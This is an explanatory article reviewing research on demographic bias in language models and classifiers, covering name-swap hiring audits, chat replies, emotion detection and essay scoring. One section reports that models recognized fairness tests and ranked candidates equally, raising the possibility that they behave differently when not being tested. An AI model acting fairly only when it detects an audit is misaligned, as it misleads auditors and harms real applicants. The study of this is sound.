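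However, the versions differed not only in name but also in titles, pronouns and gendered descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a further test of four models on 300 resumes, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of the descriptions from that of the names, titles and pronouns. With the descriptions held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate in three models in the regular recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior role. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

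Other companies might use a model to summarize resumes for a human reader. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million such summaries from four models, using 1,073 synthetic resumes and 320 first names. Average summary length differed between the groups by less than one token (a word or part of a word), and average sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

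They also ran every version twice to see how much the text varied by chance. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than a rerun did. The differences were greatest in the sentence that assessed the applicant's fit for the job, and most of them came from a small share of extreme cases. When a model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, some decisions changed with the name, but no group consistently gained. An audit that compares only group averages would miss these changes.

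### Real chat requests

Like the Texas teacher-hiring study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) swapped names in real text. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT treats its users differently depending on their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took 1.1 million distinct opening messages from real chats and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They used 30 first names to compare genders and another 320 to compare race and gender together. Using only the opening message avoided a problem with longer chats, where a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.

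GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies to the same message. Without knowing which reply went with which name, it judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. In one real request, a user asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting childcare projects to Ashley and engineering projects to Anthony would count as a stereotype.

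Such a pair can also arise by chance. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the name. A quarter of the pairs will then match the stereotype and another quarter will be its exact opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

net stereotype rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share that match its reverse

In this example the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be for a model that ignores the name.

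Across random English requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six OpenAI models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, except in travel, where a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The researchers found no significant differences in reply quality by gender or race.

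Rates for GPT-4o-mini were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions, but the same tasks had the highest rates in both cases.

To check GPT-4o's judgments, Eloundou and colleagues had people rate a sample of the same pairs, including 50 for gender. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating was 0.86 for gender. For race, it was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White. The low rates for race are therefore less certain, especially for Hispanic names. Models from Meta and Anthropic, when used as judges, did not agree with people substantially better overall.

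The study also measured the effect of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred replies. On 19 tasks, stereotype rates in four models were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this stage than before it. This supports the idea that developers' training has reduced reactions to names, at least in the outputs that training covers.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Other researchers have since extended the approach to different cues. In a Chilean case study in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), signs of a user's social class changed the content and stance of replies to matched requests, most consistently about employment. The direction of the difference again depended on the model, with some giving a group warmer replies and others giving the same group more technical ones.

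### Does the format of the question decide the result?

These studies differ in their models, texts and outcomes, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested the same 14 models on several versions of one task, which was to judge appeals for charitable aid. The models favored minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalized some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side. If this were true in general, an auditor's choice of format could determine whether a model appeared to favor or penalize those groups.

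Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 synthetic profiles in each area and presented each one under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B), in three formats:

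- **Rating:** the model scores one profile from 1 to 5.
- **Decision:** the model answers yes or no to one profile, for example on whether to shortlist the applicant.
- **Ranking:** the model puts four profiles in order and may give equal ranks.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and female names against male names, in each area and format. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the hiring gap between Black and White names reversed between rating and ranking. The gap differed between the two formats by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

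The result closest to an effect was a slight advantage for Black names in the ratings, of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending. The hiring figure is about half of what Lukk had found for charitable aid. Both intervals narrowly excluded zero before the correction, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that this could be read as a small but consistent advantage. In the yes-or-no format, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

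Finding no gap is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding gaps of known size to the triage rankings and running the same analysis.

| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise as the planted gap grows, but the test could not reliably distinguish the two smallest planted gaps from zero, and the gaps in dispute are about that size.

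Equivalence tests gave stronger evidence. They check whether the data rule out an effect of a chosen size, whereas an ordinary test checks whether an effect differs from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran chose the sizes that Lukk had reported, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions. For Black names in hiring, the data ruled out both a rating advantage and a ranking penalty that large. The researchers disclose that they added 12,000 ranked candidates after seeing their first estimate, to make the ranking result precise enough. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the same size.

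Lukk may still be right about charitable aid. Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original appeals on their five models and got estimates in the same directions, although both intervals included zero. They also allowed ties, whereas earlier audits made models rank candidates in a strict order. The reversal may depend on the charity appeals or on the forced order.

A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any group difference the study measured. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 ranking positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two figures could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether position matters more. Either way, an auditor who always listed the White-named candidate first could mistake a position effect for racial bias.

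The yes-or-no results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that several models favored Black names by about a point or more. The later study could have detected a hiring gap of about half a point across its five models combined. Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both studies, so the difference in models may explain the disagreement. The number of texts may also matter, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only when an application is close to the model's cut-off. The 12 profiles may include few such cases, while the 6,006 postings probably include many.

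### When a model recognizes the test

The simplest way to compare names in a ranking is to show a model the same application under each name. Vohra and Ravikiran included sets in which one profile appeared under four names associated with different races. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time, but they did the same when the four profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so this apparent fairness was not specific to race.

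In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request had been for. The models' free-text answers described 89% of the four-name sets as tests of fairness or bias, and also 89% of the sets that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Because identical profiles and a recognizable test always occurred together, the researchers could not determine which caused the ties.

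Under either explanation, the ties are poor evidence of how a model would treat real applicants. If the model ties the candidates because it recognizes a test, it may behave differently when it doesn't recognize one. If it ties them because the profiles are identical, it is following the instruction that allowed equal ranks, and real applicants never submit four identical resumes. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore did not estimate bias from these sets. Lukk had found a similar pattern for charitable aid. Models overwhelmingly split the money equally between appeals that differed only in the name, but gaps were several times larger when the test was disguised.

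To disguise their own test, Vohra and Ravikiran put four profiles of different quality in each set. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. No single request looked like a comparison of races, but the researchers could still compare races by averaging over many requests. The models never ranked all four candidates equally, and their written responses described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests.

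The recognition rate depends heavily on how the researcher asks. When the question came with a list of possible purposes, the models chose a fairness test for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of placebo sets, in which all four names came from the same group. Including a fairness test in the list seems to have prompted that answer. Even an answer in the model's own words is only a description of the request, which may differ from what affected the model's output.

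The models described 0% of single profiles as fairness tests in their own words, so recognizing the test is unlikely to explain the small gaps in the rating and decision formats. The same may be true of the callback study by Gao and colleagues, which also showed one candidate at a time.

### Texts that differ in more than the name

Even widely used test materials can vary more than the name or group. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, examined a set of prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. Each prompt describes a person and asks for a decision, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. A language model had written the versions for different groups, and it had also changed other parts of the prompts.

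Christian and Mazor sorted 9,450 prompts into 1,890 sets of five that should have differed only in the person's race. After they removed the word for race, 91% of the sets still contained differences. In a scenario about joining the military, the prompts called a 60-year-old White man "old", a 60-year-old Black man "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman "young". In one about a film award, the prompt for a 30-year-old Native American woman had five typing errors, while the prompt for a White man of the same age had none. Two scenarios also broke the rule that "yes" should be the better outcome for the person, including one that asked whether to suspend someone's account permanently.

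These prompts state race and gender explicitly. Christian and Mazor did not check another part of the dataset, which conveys them through names. They rewrote 65 of the scenarios as strict templates, and the two models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, still gave more favorable answers for some groups, including Black people. The errors in the prompts therefore do not explain all such bias, but they make the effect sizes from the original set unreliable.

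The same kind of error can arise from how a tester assigns names to texts. When Vohra and Ravikiran tried new wordings of their hiring instructions, one wording seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black names. But in that part of the study, their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. The penalty shrank to 0.01 points when they compared the same applications under both sets of names. Auditors can catch both errors by removing the names and group words and checking that every group has exactly the same texts.

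Even when the texts are identical across groups, the result can depend on which template the tester chose. Short templates were once the usual way to test for bias, as in the Equity Evaluation Corpus for emotion detection. In 2022, Seshadri and colleagues showed that rewording templates without changing their meaning could substantially change the measured bias. Selvam and colleagues then found that small, harmless edits to two established bias tests could also change the measured bias substantially.

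The models in the newest study were less sensitive to wording. After Vohra and Ravikiran corrected the assignment of names, two rewordings of one short instruction changed the hiring gap between Black and White names by no more than 0.02 rating points. Two rewordings are limited evidence, and the result for a single request can still depend on its wording. In the "ece" example from Eloundou and colleagues, the difference between Ashley and Anthony disappeared when the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

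## What do measurements on text by self-identified people find?

Most of the name-swap tests above had no right answers, so they could not compare error rates. Emotion detection and essay scoring do have right answers for real texts by people whose group is known. People can tag a post with their own mood, and trained raters have graded large collections of student essays. Chat datasets such as PRISM also record who the users are, but they have no right answers.

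### Emotions in posts by men and women

TalkLife is a social media platform where people post about their feelings and tag each post with a mood. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) treated these tags as the correct answers. They chose 16 of the 64 moods, including lonely, furious and excited, and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative. They kept posts of moderate length by users who had given their gender as male or female, which left 1,711,514 posts from 146,883 people.

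The researchers ran nine conventional classifiers and nine language models on the posts without giving them the author's gender. Six of the classifiers were small neural networks trained to detect sentiment or emotion. The other three were dictionaries, which score a text by looking up its words.

A valence error means the classifier called a negative post positive, or the reverse. A salience error means it called an emotional post neutral. The rate for each kind of error excludes posts with the other kind. If a classifier labels a third of the sad posts positive, a third neutral and a third negative, both rates are 50% and the total error is 67%.

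| Level of analysis | Comparisons | Valence error significantly higher for men | Significantly higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Emotion | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Mood tag | 144 | 115 | 0 |

These counts cover only the nine conventional classifiers, for which the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. The comparisons overlap, because the same posts appear at all three levels. The analysis of the nine language models was not pre-registered, so those results are exploratory, but all nine models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. To protect users' privacy, the researchers sent no posts to outside services. They instead used open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, which they could run on their own machines, so the larger commercial models remain untested.

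Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the bias came from human annotators, whose labels are used to train many classifiers. They tested this with 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written by someone recalling a particular emotion. Five people guessed the emotion behind each description from a list of seven. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. That comparison treats all 5,005 guesses as independent, although each text received five. When the majority answer for each text is used instead, the error rates are 23.4% and 18.2%, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

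The annotators' errors fit the suspicion, but men's texts may also contain less evidence of what the writer felt. A dictionary scores words without using the author's gender, so at least part of the gap must be a content effect, meaning that it comes from what men write. Some errors may be unavoidable, because a mood tag describes the writer and not the text. If a man tags a post about football as sad, even a careful reader may not be able to tell that he was sad.

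### How an error gap distorts a comparison

Researchers often use these classifiers to compare groups, for example to find out whether people in one city post more sad messages than people in another. Smirnov and colleagues calculated how large a false difference the error gap could create. Suppose that the same share s of posts expresses sadness in two groups, one all women and the other all men. A classifier misses a share e of the women's sad posts and e + Δ of the men's. It therefore detects sadness in s(1 − e) of the women's posts and s(1 − e − Δ) of the men's. The relative difference between them is the bias attribution factor:

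bias attribution factor = (1 − e)/(1 − e − Δ) − 1

The true share s cancels out. With e = 0.30 and Δ = 0.05, the factor is 0.70/0.65 − 1, or 7.7%. If a fifth of the posts in each group are sad, the classifier detects sadness in 14% of the women's posts and 13% of the men's. The same 5-point gap produces a larger factor when the classifier misses more sad posts overall. With e = 0.60, the factor is 0.40/0.35 − 1, or 14.3%.

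In the TalkLife data, the factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the model and mood-tag combinations and peaked at about 50%. Averaged across models, it was 24% for excited posts, 17% for furious ones and 4% for annoyed ones. For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite a 40% increase in sadness in the US after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

Real comparisons are rarely between a group of only women and a group of only men. If one group is 60% women and the other is 40% women, the false difference in the first example falls from 7.7% to 1.5%. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which are posts counted as sad that aren't.

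### What templates found for the same kind of system

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested emotion detection with templates. Its Equity Evaluation Corpus contains 8,640 sentences, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", built from 11 templates. Each template has a slot for a first name or a phrase such as "this man" or "my daughter". Fifty teams in a competition ran 219 systems on these sentences. Each system rated the intensity of one emotion, or how positive the sentence was, from 0 to 1.

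Depending on the task, about three quarters or more of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender, and an even larger share consistently gave higher scores to one race. Most rated sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names higher for joy and positive feeling. The differences were small. Among systems with a significant difference, they averaged at most about 0.03 for gender and 0.01 for race. The largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34.

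A system with no significant gender difference was not necessarily less sensitive to gender. On anger, the 12 systems with no significant difference shifted their ratings by an average of about 0.04 in each direction, but these shifts were erratic and canceled out. The systems that consistently rated women higher shifted by less than 0.02. Most of the systems with no significant difference also performed poorly on real tweets.

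Name-swap tests compare scores on otherwise identical sentences, so they can't reveal gaps in error rates on real posts that come from differences in how people write. Suppose a classifier detects anger only from openly angry words, which appear in 80% of women's angry posts but only 70% of men's. The classifier would miss 20% of the women's angry posts and 30% of the men's, but swapping "this man" for "this woman" in a sentence would not change its score.

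The corpus also has no correct intensity scores, and its templates vary the gender of the person in the sentence, not the gender of the author. On the fear task, 23 of 46 systems rated sentences about men higher, and 12 rated sentences about women higher. On TalkLife, classifiers were more likely to miss that an anxious or frightened post was negative when a man had written it. An auditor who had only the fear-task results might have concluded that such systems readily notice men's fear.

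Kiritchenko and Mohammad said they had not examined accuracy on text written by different groups, and proposed it as future work. The TalkLife study did examine this, but it can't show how a classifier reacts to a name or a word for gender.

### Essay scores and first language

The main source for essay scoring is PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 6, and the data include each student's gender, race and first-language background. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues used 5,592 of these essays on six topics. In separate sessions, they asked GPT-4o to guess the student's gender, guess whether the student was a native English speaker, and score the essay.

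GPT-4o gave a definite answer about first language for 99% of the essays, and its accuracy averaged about 82% across topics. But 90% of the students were native speakers, so calling everyone native would have been right more often. GPT-4o beat that guess on only one topic, distance learning, which had the most non-native writers. There it was right 86% of the time, against 75% for the guess. It picked up some signs of first language but mistook many native speakers for non-native ones. For gender, it answered "uncertain" on 92% of the essays and was right on 92% of the rest.

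GPT-4o's scores were about equally accurate for boys and girls. For first language, the result depended on whether the model had identified the student correctly. Among students it had identified, its scores missed the human score by 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the others, its scores missed by 0.04 points more for native writers. Neither figure shows whether the model marked non-native writers too high or too low.

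Yang and colleagues connect this pattern to earlier evidence that scoring bias can stem from demographic information in a model. But sorting the essays this way could produce the pattern even if the model doesn't use any guess about the student when it scores the essay. The students GPT-4o identified correctly are those whose writing looks typical of their group, native or non-native. If the model scores one style less accurately, the gap between native and non-native students will be largest among them. Among the misidentified students, the native speakers write like non-native speakers and vice versa, so the gap should shrink or reverse.

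GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models may infer more about a writer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers to match with the writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and GPT-4o 25%, no better than guessing. Lee used texts whose style was unusual for the writer's age, and three texts are too few to estimate a general rate.

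### When differences in skill produce a gap

A grader that avoids extreme scores will make different errors for groups that differ in skill, even if it gives equally good essays the same score. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays without showing it any graded examples. According to The Hechinger Report, which covered a draft of the study, GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points below the human raters, and Asian American students about 1.1 points below. But Asian American students wrote the best essays on average, and GPT-4o gave only three 6s, compared with 732 from the human raters.

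Suppose a grader's score rises by only 0.7 points for each extra point from the human raters. A group whose essays average 0.6 points above the others' will then lose 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points more than the others, close to the actual difference of 0.2. The 0.7 is invented, so this shows only that compressed scores could explain the gap.

Compression can also raise the scores of groups with lower human averages. Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained an older and much smaller language model on ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 student essays. Its scores exceeded human scores by 0.20 points for students with disabilities, whose human scores averaged 2.36, and by 0.10 points for other students, who averaged 3.03. The excess was 0.14 points for Black students and 0.07 for Asian and Pacific Islander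 students, who had the higher human average. White students fit the pattern less well, because their human average was also high but the excess was 0.13 points.

Comparing only essays with the same human score should remove this effect, provided the human scores are precise enough. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) compared essays this way, using 12,100 from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays came equally from speakers of 11 languages, and the public data place each one in a low, medium or high band. The grader was Gemma 3, an open-weight model that Gayed had trained further on 480 other essays. Within every band, it scored speakers of four European languages above speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, by 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

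Gayed offers two explanations. European writers may really be nearer the top of the high band, which runs from 4.0 to 5.0, or the model may react to traces of a first language that the scoring guide does not count. The data fit the first explanation somewhat better. In the table, the offset is the average distance of a group's scores from those of all essays in the same band, in standard deviations.

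| First language | Essays that human raters put in the high band | Model's offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

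The two columns rank the languages in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. One would expect this if groups with more strong writers also have better writers within each band. The correlation does not rule out bias, because the model could be penalizing too heavily the same features that human raters mark down.

A real difference in English skill is a good reason for a lower score on an English test, but usually not on a physics test. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports that weak language led to scores that were too low in physics.

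### Adding labels and names to real essays

Other researchers have kept the essays the same and changed what they told the model about the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, write feedback on 600 PERSUADE essays. The prompt either gave no information about the student or added a label, such as a sentence saying that the student was Black. For each label, they found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback. The words for Black students included "powerful", "perspective" and "systemic", while words about evidence and grammar became less common. The label raised the share of these 20 words from 1.0% to 2.9%.

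Names such as Lakisha also produced some of this language, but their effects were smaller and less consistent. The labels' effects were often about ten times as large as those of the students' actual characteristics. That comparison favors the labels because Tan and colleagues built the word lists from the labeled feedback. Models may respond to Black students' writing with words that aren't on those lists.

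Demographic labels can also change scores. Ch'ng and Chua trained a second version of their grader with the student's demographic details placed before the essay. Average scores rose in every group, by 0.17 points for economically disadvantaged students and 0.11 for others. The first version's averages were already higher than the human ones, so the labels widened the gap.

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a 2026 conference study, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 on writing by 652 adolescents. Adding demographic details raised scores by about 2 points out of 100 when the prompt had no scoring guide. Scores rose significantly for White, Hispanic and mixed-race students but not for Black or Asian students. The details combined the students' real characteristics with invented incomes and religions, so it is unclear which caused the increase. In an earlier test by Warr, described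 in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 instead gave the same writing lower scores when the student's profile mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming school.

Names alone seem to have weaker effects on grading. *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?* (Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues, 2024) swapped names mentioned in essays by second-language learners, and Ch'ng and Chua summarize the result as no apparent effect. The names were not necessarily the students' own. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) changed only the filename of documents that three frontier models were judging. Filenames that referred to a person raised the scores, and an Asian name brought no penalty. The size and direction of the effect varied with the document and the label.

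### Weak points of real text with a right answer

People who supply such data may not resemble the rest of their group. TalkLife users chose a platform for sharing feelings, and men who avoid it may express emotions differently. The 652 adolescents came from a trial of mental health programs whose sample was 88% assigned female at birth and 79% LGBQ+. Group information can also be missing. In ASAP 2.0, 16% of the essays lack data on economic and disability status.

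Large datasets can still contain very small groups. On one of Yang and colleagues' six topics, only 26 essays were by non-native speakers. If the size of the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across essays, the average for 26 essays has a standard error of about 0.12 points, more than half the 0.21-point gap they found overall. On at least two topics, the gap among correctly identified students was reversed. Two thirds of the non-native writers wrote about distance learning, so the overall result partly reflects how GPT-4o scores essays on that topic.

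The texts are also old. The TalkLife posts date from 2011 to 2019, the PERSUADE essays from 2015 to 2019 and the TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007. Slang and school assignments have changed since then. Newer models' training data may also include public essays and their scores, which would make the models look more accurate than they are on new work.

A finding of no bias also has limits. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no language or gender bias in the scoring of French certification essays, but linked this result to strong agreement among the human raters. Bias could still affect essays on which raters disagree. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), models agreed with human raters least on partly correct answers, so a group that writes more of these answers will receive more wrong scores.

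A student can't supply the correct grade for an essay the way a writer can supply the correct mood tag, so audits compare models with human scores, which may themselves be biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that differences in human scores for Black students may reflect rater bias, unequal schooling or both. If raters mark a group 0.2 points too low and a model scores it correctly, the model will appear to overrate that group by 0.2 points. A model can also learn the raters' bias and make it worse. Ch'ng and Chua report that Kwako and Ormerod's *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (2024) found that a model trained on PERSUADE magnified small biases in the human scores.

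## What happens when the same real records are tested both ways?

Most of the name-swap tests and studies of real writers above used different models, texts and tasks, so an auditor can't compare their results directly. The Texas teacher-hiring study is an exception, because Gaebler and colleagues compared a model's ratings of real applicants by race and gender, then swapped the names on the same applications and collected new ratings. Their 2024 preprint covers eight models, and the version in *Behavioral Science & Policy*, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven.

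### Who recorded the applicants' race

One coder assigned each applicant's race and gender from the interview videos, so the study did not use self-identified data. According to the article's *Supplemental Material*, a second coder checked 50 applicants and agreed with the first on gender for 98% and on race for 90%.

Disagreement on that scale would slightly shrink a measured gap. If two groups are similar in size and each coder independently mislabels about 5% of the applicants, the coders will disagree on about 10%, and the measured gap will be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times the true one. Two coders can also make the same mistake, which a check of their agreement would miss.

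### Ratings of the real applicants

Of the 801 applicants in the study, 67% were women. By race and ethnicity, 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic. Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the resume and a transcript of the interview. The model summarized the candidate's qualifications and rated their experience, professionalism and fit. It also gave an overall hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

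The researchers then calculated adverse impact ratios, the statistic that New York City's audit law requires, at three cut-offs.

| Rating that counts as selection | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Black and Hispanic applicants selected more often than White applicants | Women selected more often than men |
| 4 or 5 | White applicants selected more often | Near parity |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Near parity | Near parity |

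The race result can reverse between cut-offs if one group's ratings are more spread out. In an invented example, 25% of Black applicants get a 5 and 50% get a 4, while 21% of White applicants get a 5 and 58% get a 4. The ratio of Black to White selection rates is 25/21 = 1.19 if only applicants rated 5 are selected, but 75/79 = 0.95 if those rated 4 are selected too. An employer with few interview slots and one with many would get opposite results from the same ratings.

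Chance could also explain the reversal. The preprint reports that 23% of applicants got a 5, though its shares for the four ratings add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. Suppose the model's true selection rate at that cut-off is 23% for every group. With about 360 Black and 312 White applicants, the ratio of their selection rates would fall between about 0.76 and 1.32 in 95% of samples. For the roughly 80 Hispanic applicants, the range would be 0.64 to 1.57. In about a third of those samples, one group's rate would be less than four-fifths of the other's.

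The researchers repeated the comparison with all eleven models. Almost every model could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. Claude Instant gave no minority applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cut-off was zero. But some models gave high ratings much less often than others, and a ratio based on a few top ratings is unreliable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from the program that funded the study, calls the ratios too imprecise for strong conclusions.

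Gaebler and colleagues point out that women and minority applicants in this pool may have been better qualified. Adding more applicants would make the ratios more precise, but it would not show whether qualifications explain them.

### The same applications under eight identities

The researchers swapped names to separate the language model's reaction to identity from differences in qualifications. They drew the names for the eight versions of each application from a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. They used a statistical model to find the 20 pairs of first and last names most strongly associated with each group, so these names are much more distinctive than most people's.

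To check that the names worked as cues, Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B sometimes refused or gave unusable answers, but when they named a group, it was usually the intended one. Small name effects are therefore unlikely to be due to the models being unable to infer race and gender from the names. However, a model that can identify a group when asked may still make little use of it when rating an application.

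The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones. They also generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher than the White ones, though the differences were smaller in Mistral's two models. Gaebler and colleagues plot these effects on a scale from about −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In the *Supplemental Material*, hiring rates differ by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs.

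With 801 applicants, a gap of a few points between real groups is hard to distinguish from chance, because its standard error is about 3 points. The name swap can detect smaller effects because every application appears under all eight identities, so differences between applicants cancel out.

The researchers tried several variations on GPT-3.5:

- They reworded the instructions by translating them into another language and back.
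- They dropped the written summary, or gave the model only the resume.
- They told the model to follow EEOC guidelines.
- They replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to a racially diverse student body.

The pattern persisted each time. The group differences hardly changed in a further analysis that gave each name its own effect, so a few unusual names do not explain the differences. The 20 names for a group could still share another association, such as social class.

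In the published article, Gaebler and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the preference for women and minorities comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers try to correct a model's biases.

### Removing the names

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate the real applications with names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender removed. The adverse impact ratios changed relatively little. When they repeated this with the other models, almost all would still have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off.

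In the notation of the first section, the gap that remains is

blinded gap = E_a f(X, blank) − E_b f(X, blank)

Neither group's texts have names here, so this is a content effect. The original equation measures the content effect with group b's names on everyone's texts, so the two effects can differ if the model responds differently to anonymous and named applications.

A small change after blinding is compatible with a name effect of a few percentage points. Suppose the model selects 76% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants at a cut-off of 4, and that Black names add 2 points to the Black selection rate. The observed gap of −4 points is then the sum of a name effect of +2 and a content effect of −6. Removing the names would lower the Black selection rate to 74% and the ratio of Black to White selection rates from 0.95 to 0.93. With 801 applicants, the ratio is too imprecise to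 detect that change.

These figures are invented, but their signs match the study's results. At a cut-off of 4, GPT-3.5 selected White applicants more often, but in the name swaps it rated versions with minority names higher on average. If it also preferred minority names at that cut-off, the content of the applications must have favored White applicants by more than the observed gap. The ratios are too uncertain to establish this.

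Gaebler and colleagues did not calculate the split, and their data would give only an approximation. They averaged the name effect over everyone's applications, not just those from one group. The swapped versions also had a randomly chosen college, while the unaltered applications kept the real one. If the model reacts to historically Black colleges, that reaction is part of the observed gap but not of the measured name effect, so subtracting the name effect from the gap would attribute the reaction to the applications' content.

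### What can a model tell from an application without a name?

One explanation for the remaining gap is that the model inferred race or gender from the rest of the application. An applicant may have held a job that mostly women do, or speak a dialect associated with one group. Gaebler and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the coded race and gender from the text. In the preprint, removing names and other obvious signs made the classifier somewhat less accurate. In the published version, which used a more capable model to represent the text, removing them made little difference to its accuracy.

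Later studies found that language models can make such inferences themselves. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added hints such as hobbies, activities and languages to anonymized resumes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.925 to 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 at identifying gender. The researchers planted these hints, so real resumes may reveal less.

But a model that can infer a person's group does not necessarily treat that person differently. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 resumes that suggested one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, with no difference in the languages listed. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They always identified it when the hints were strong, but did so between 9% and 69% of the time when the hints were faint. However, scores varied only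 very slightly between backgrounds.

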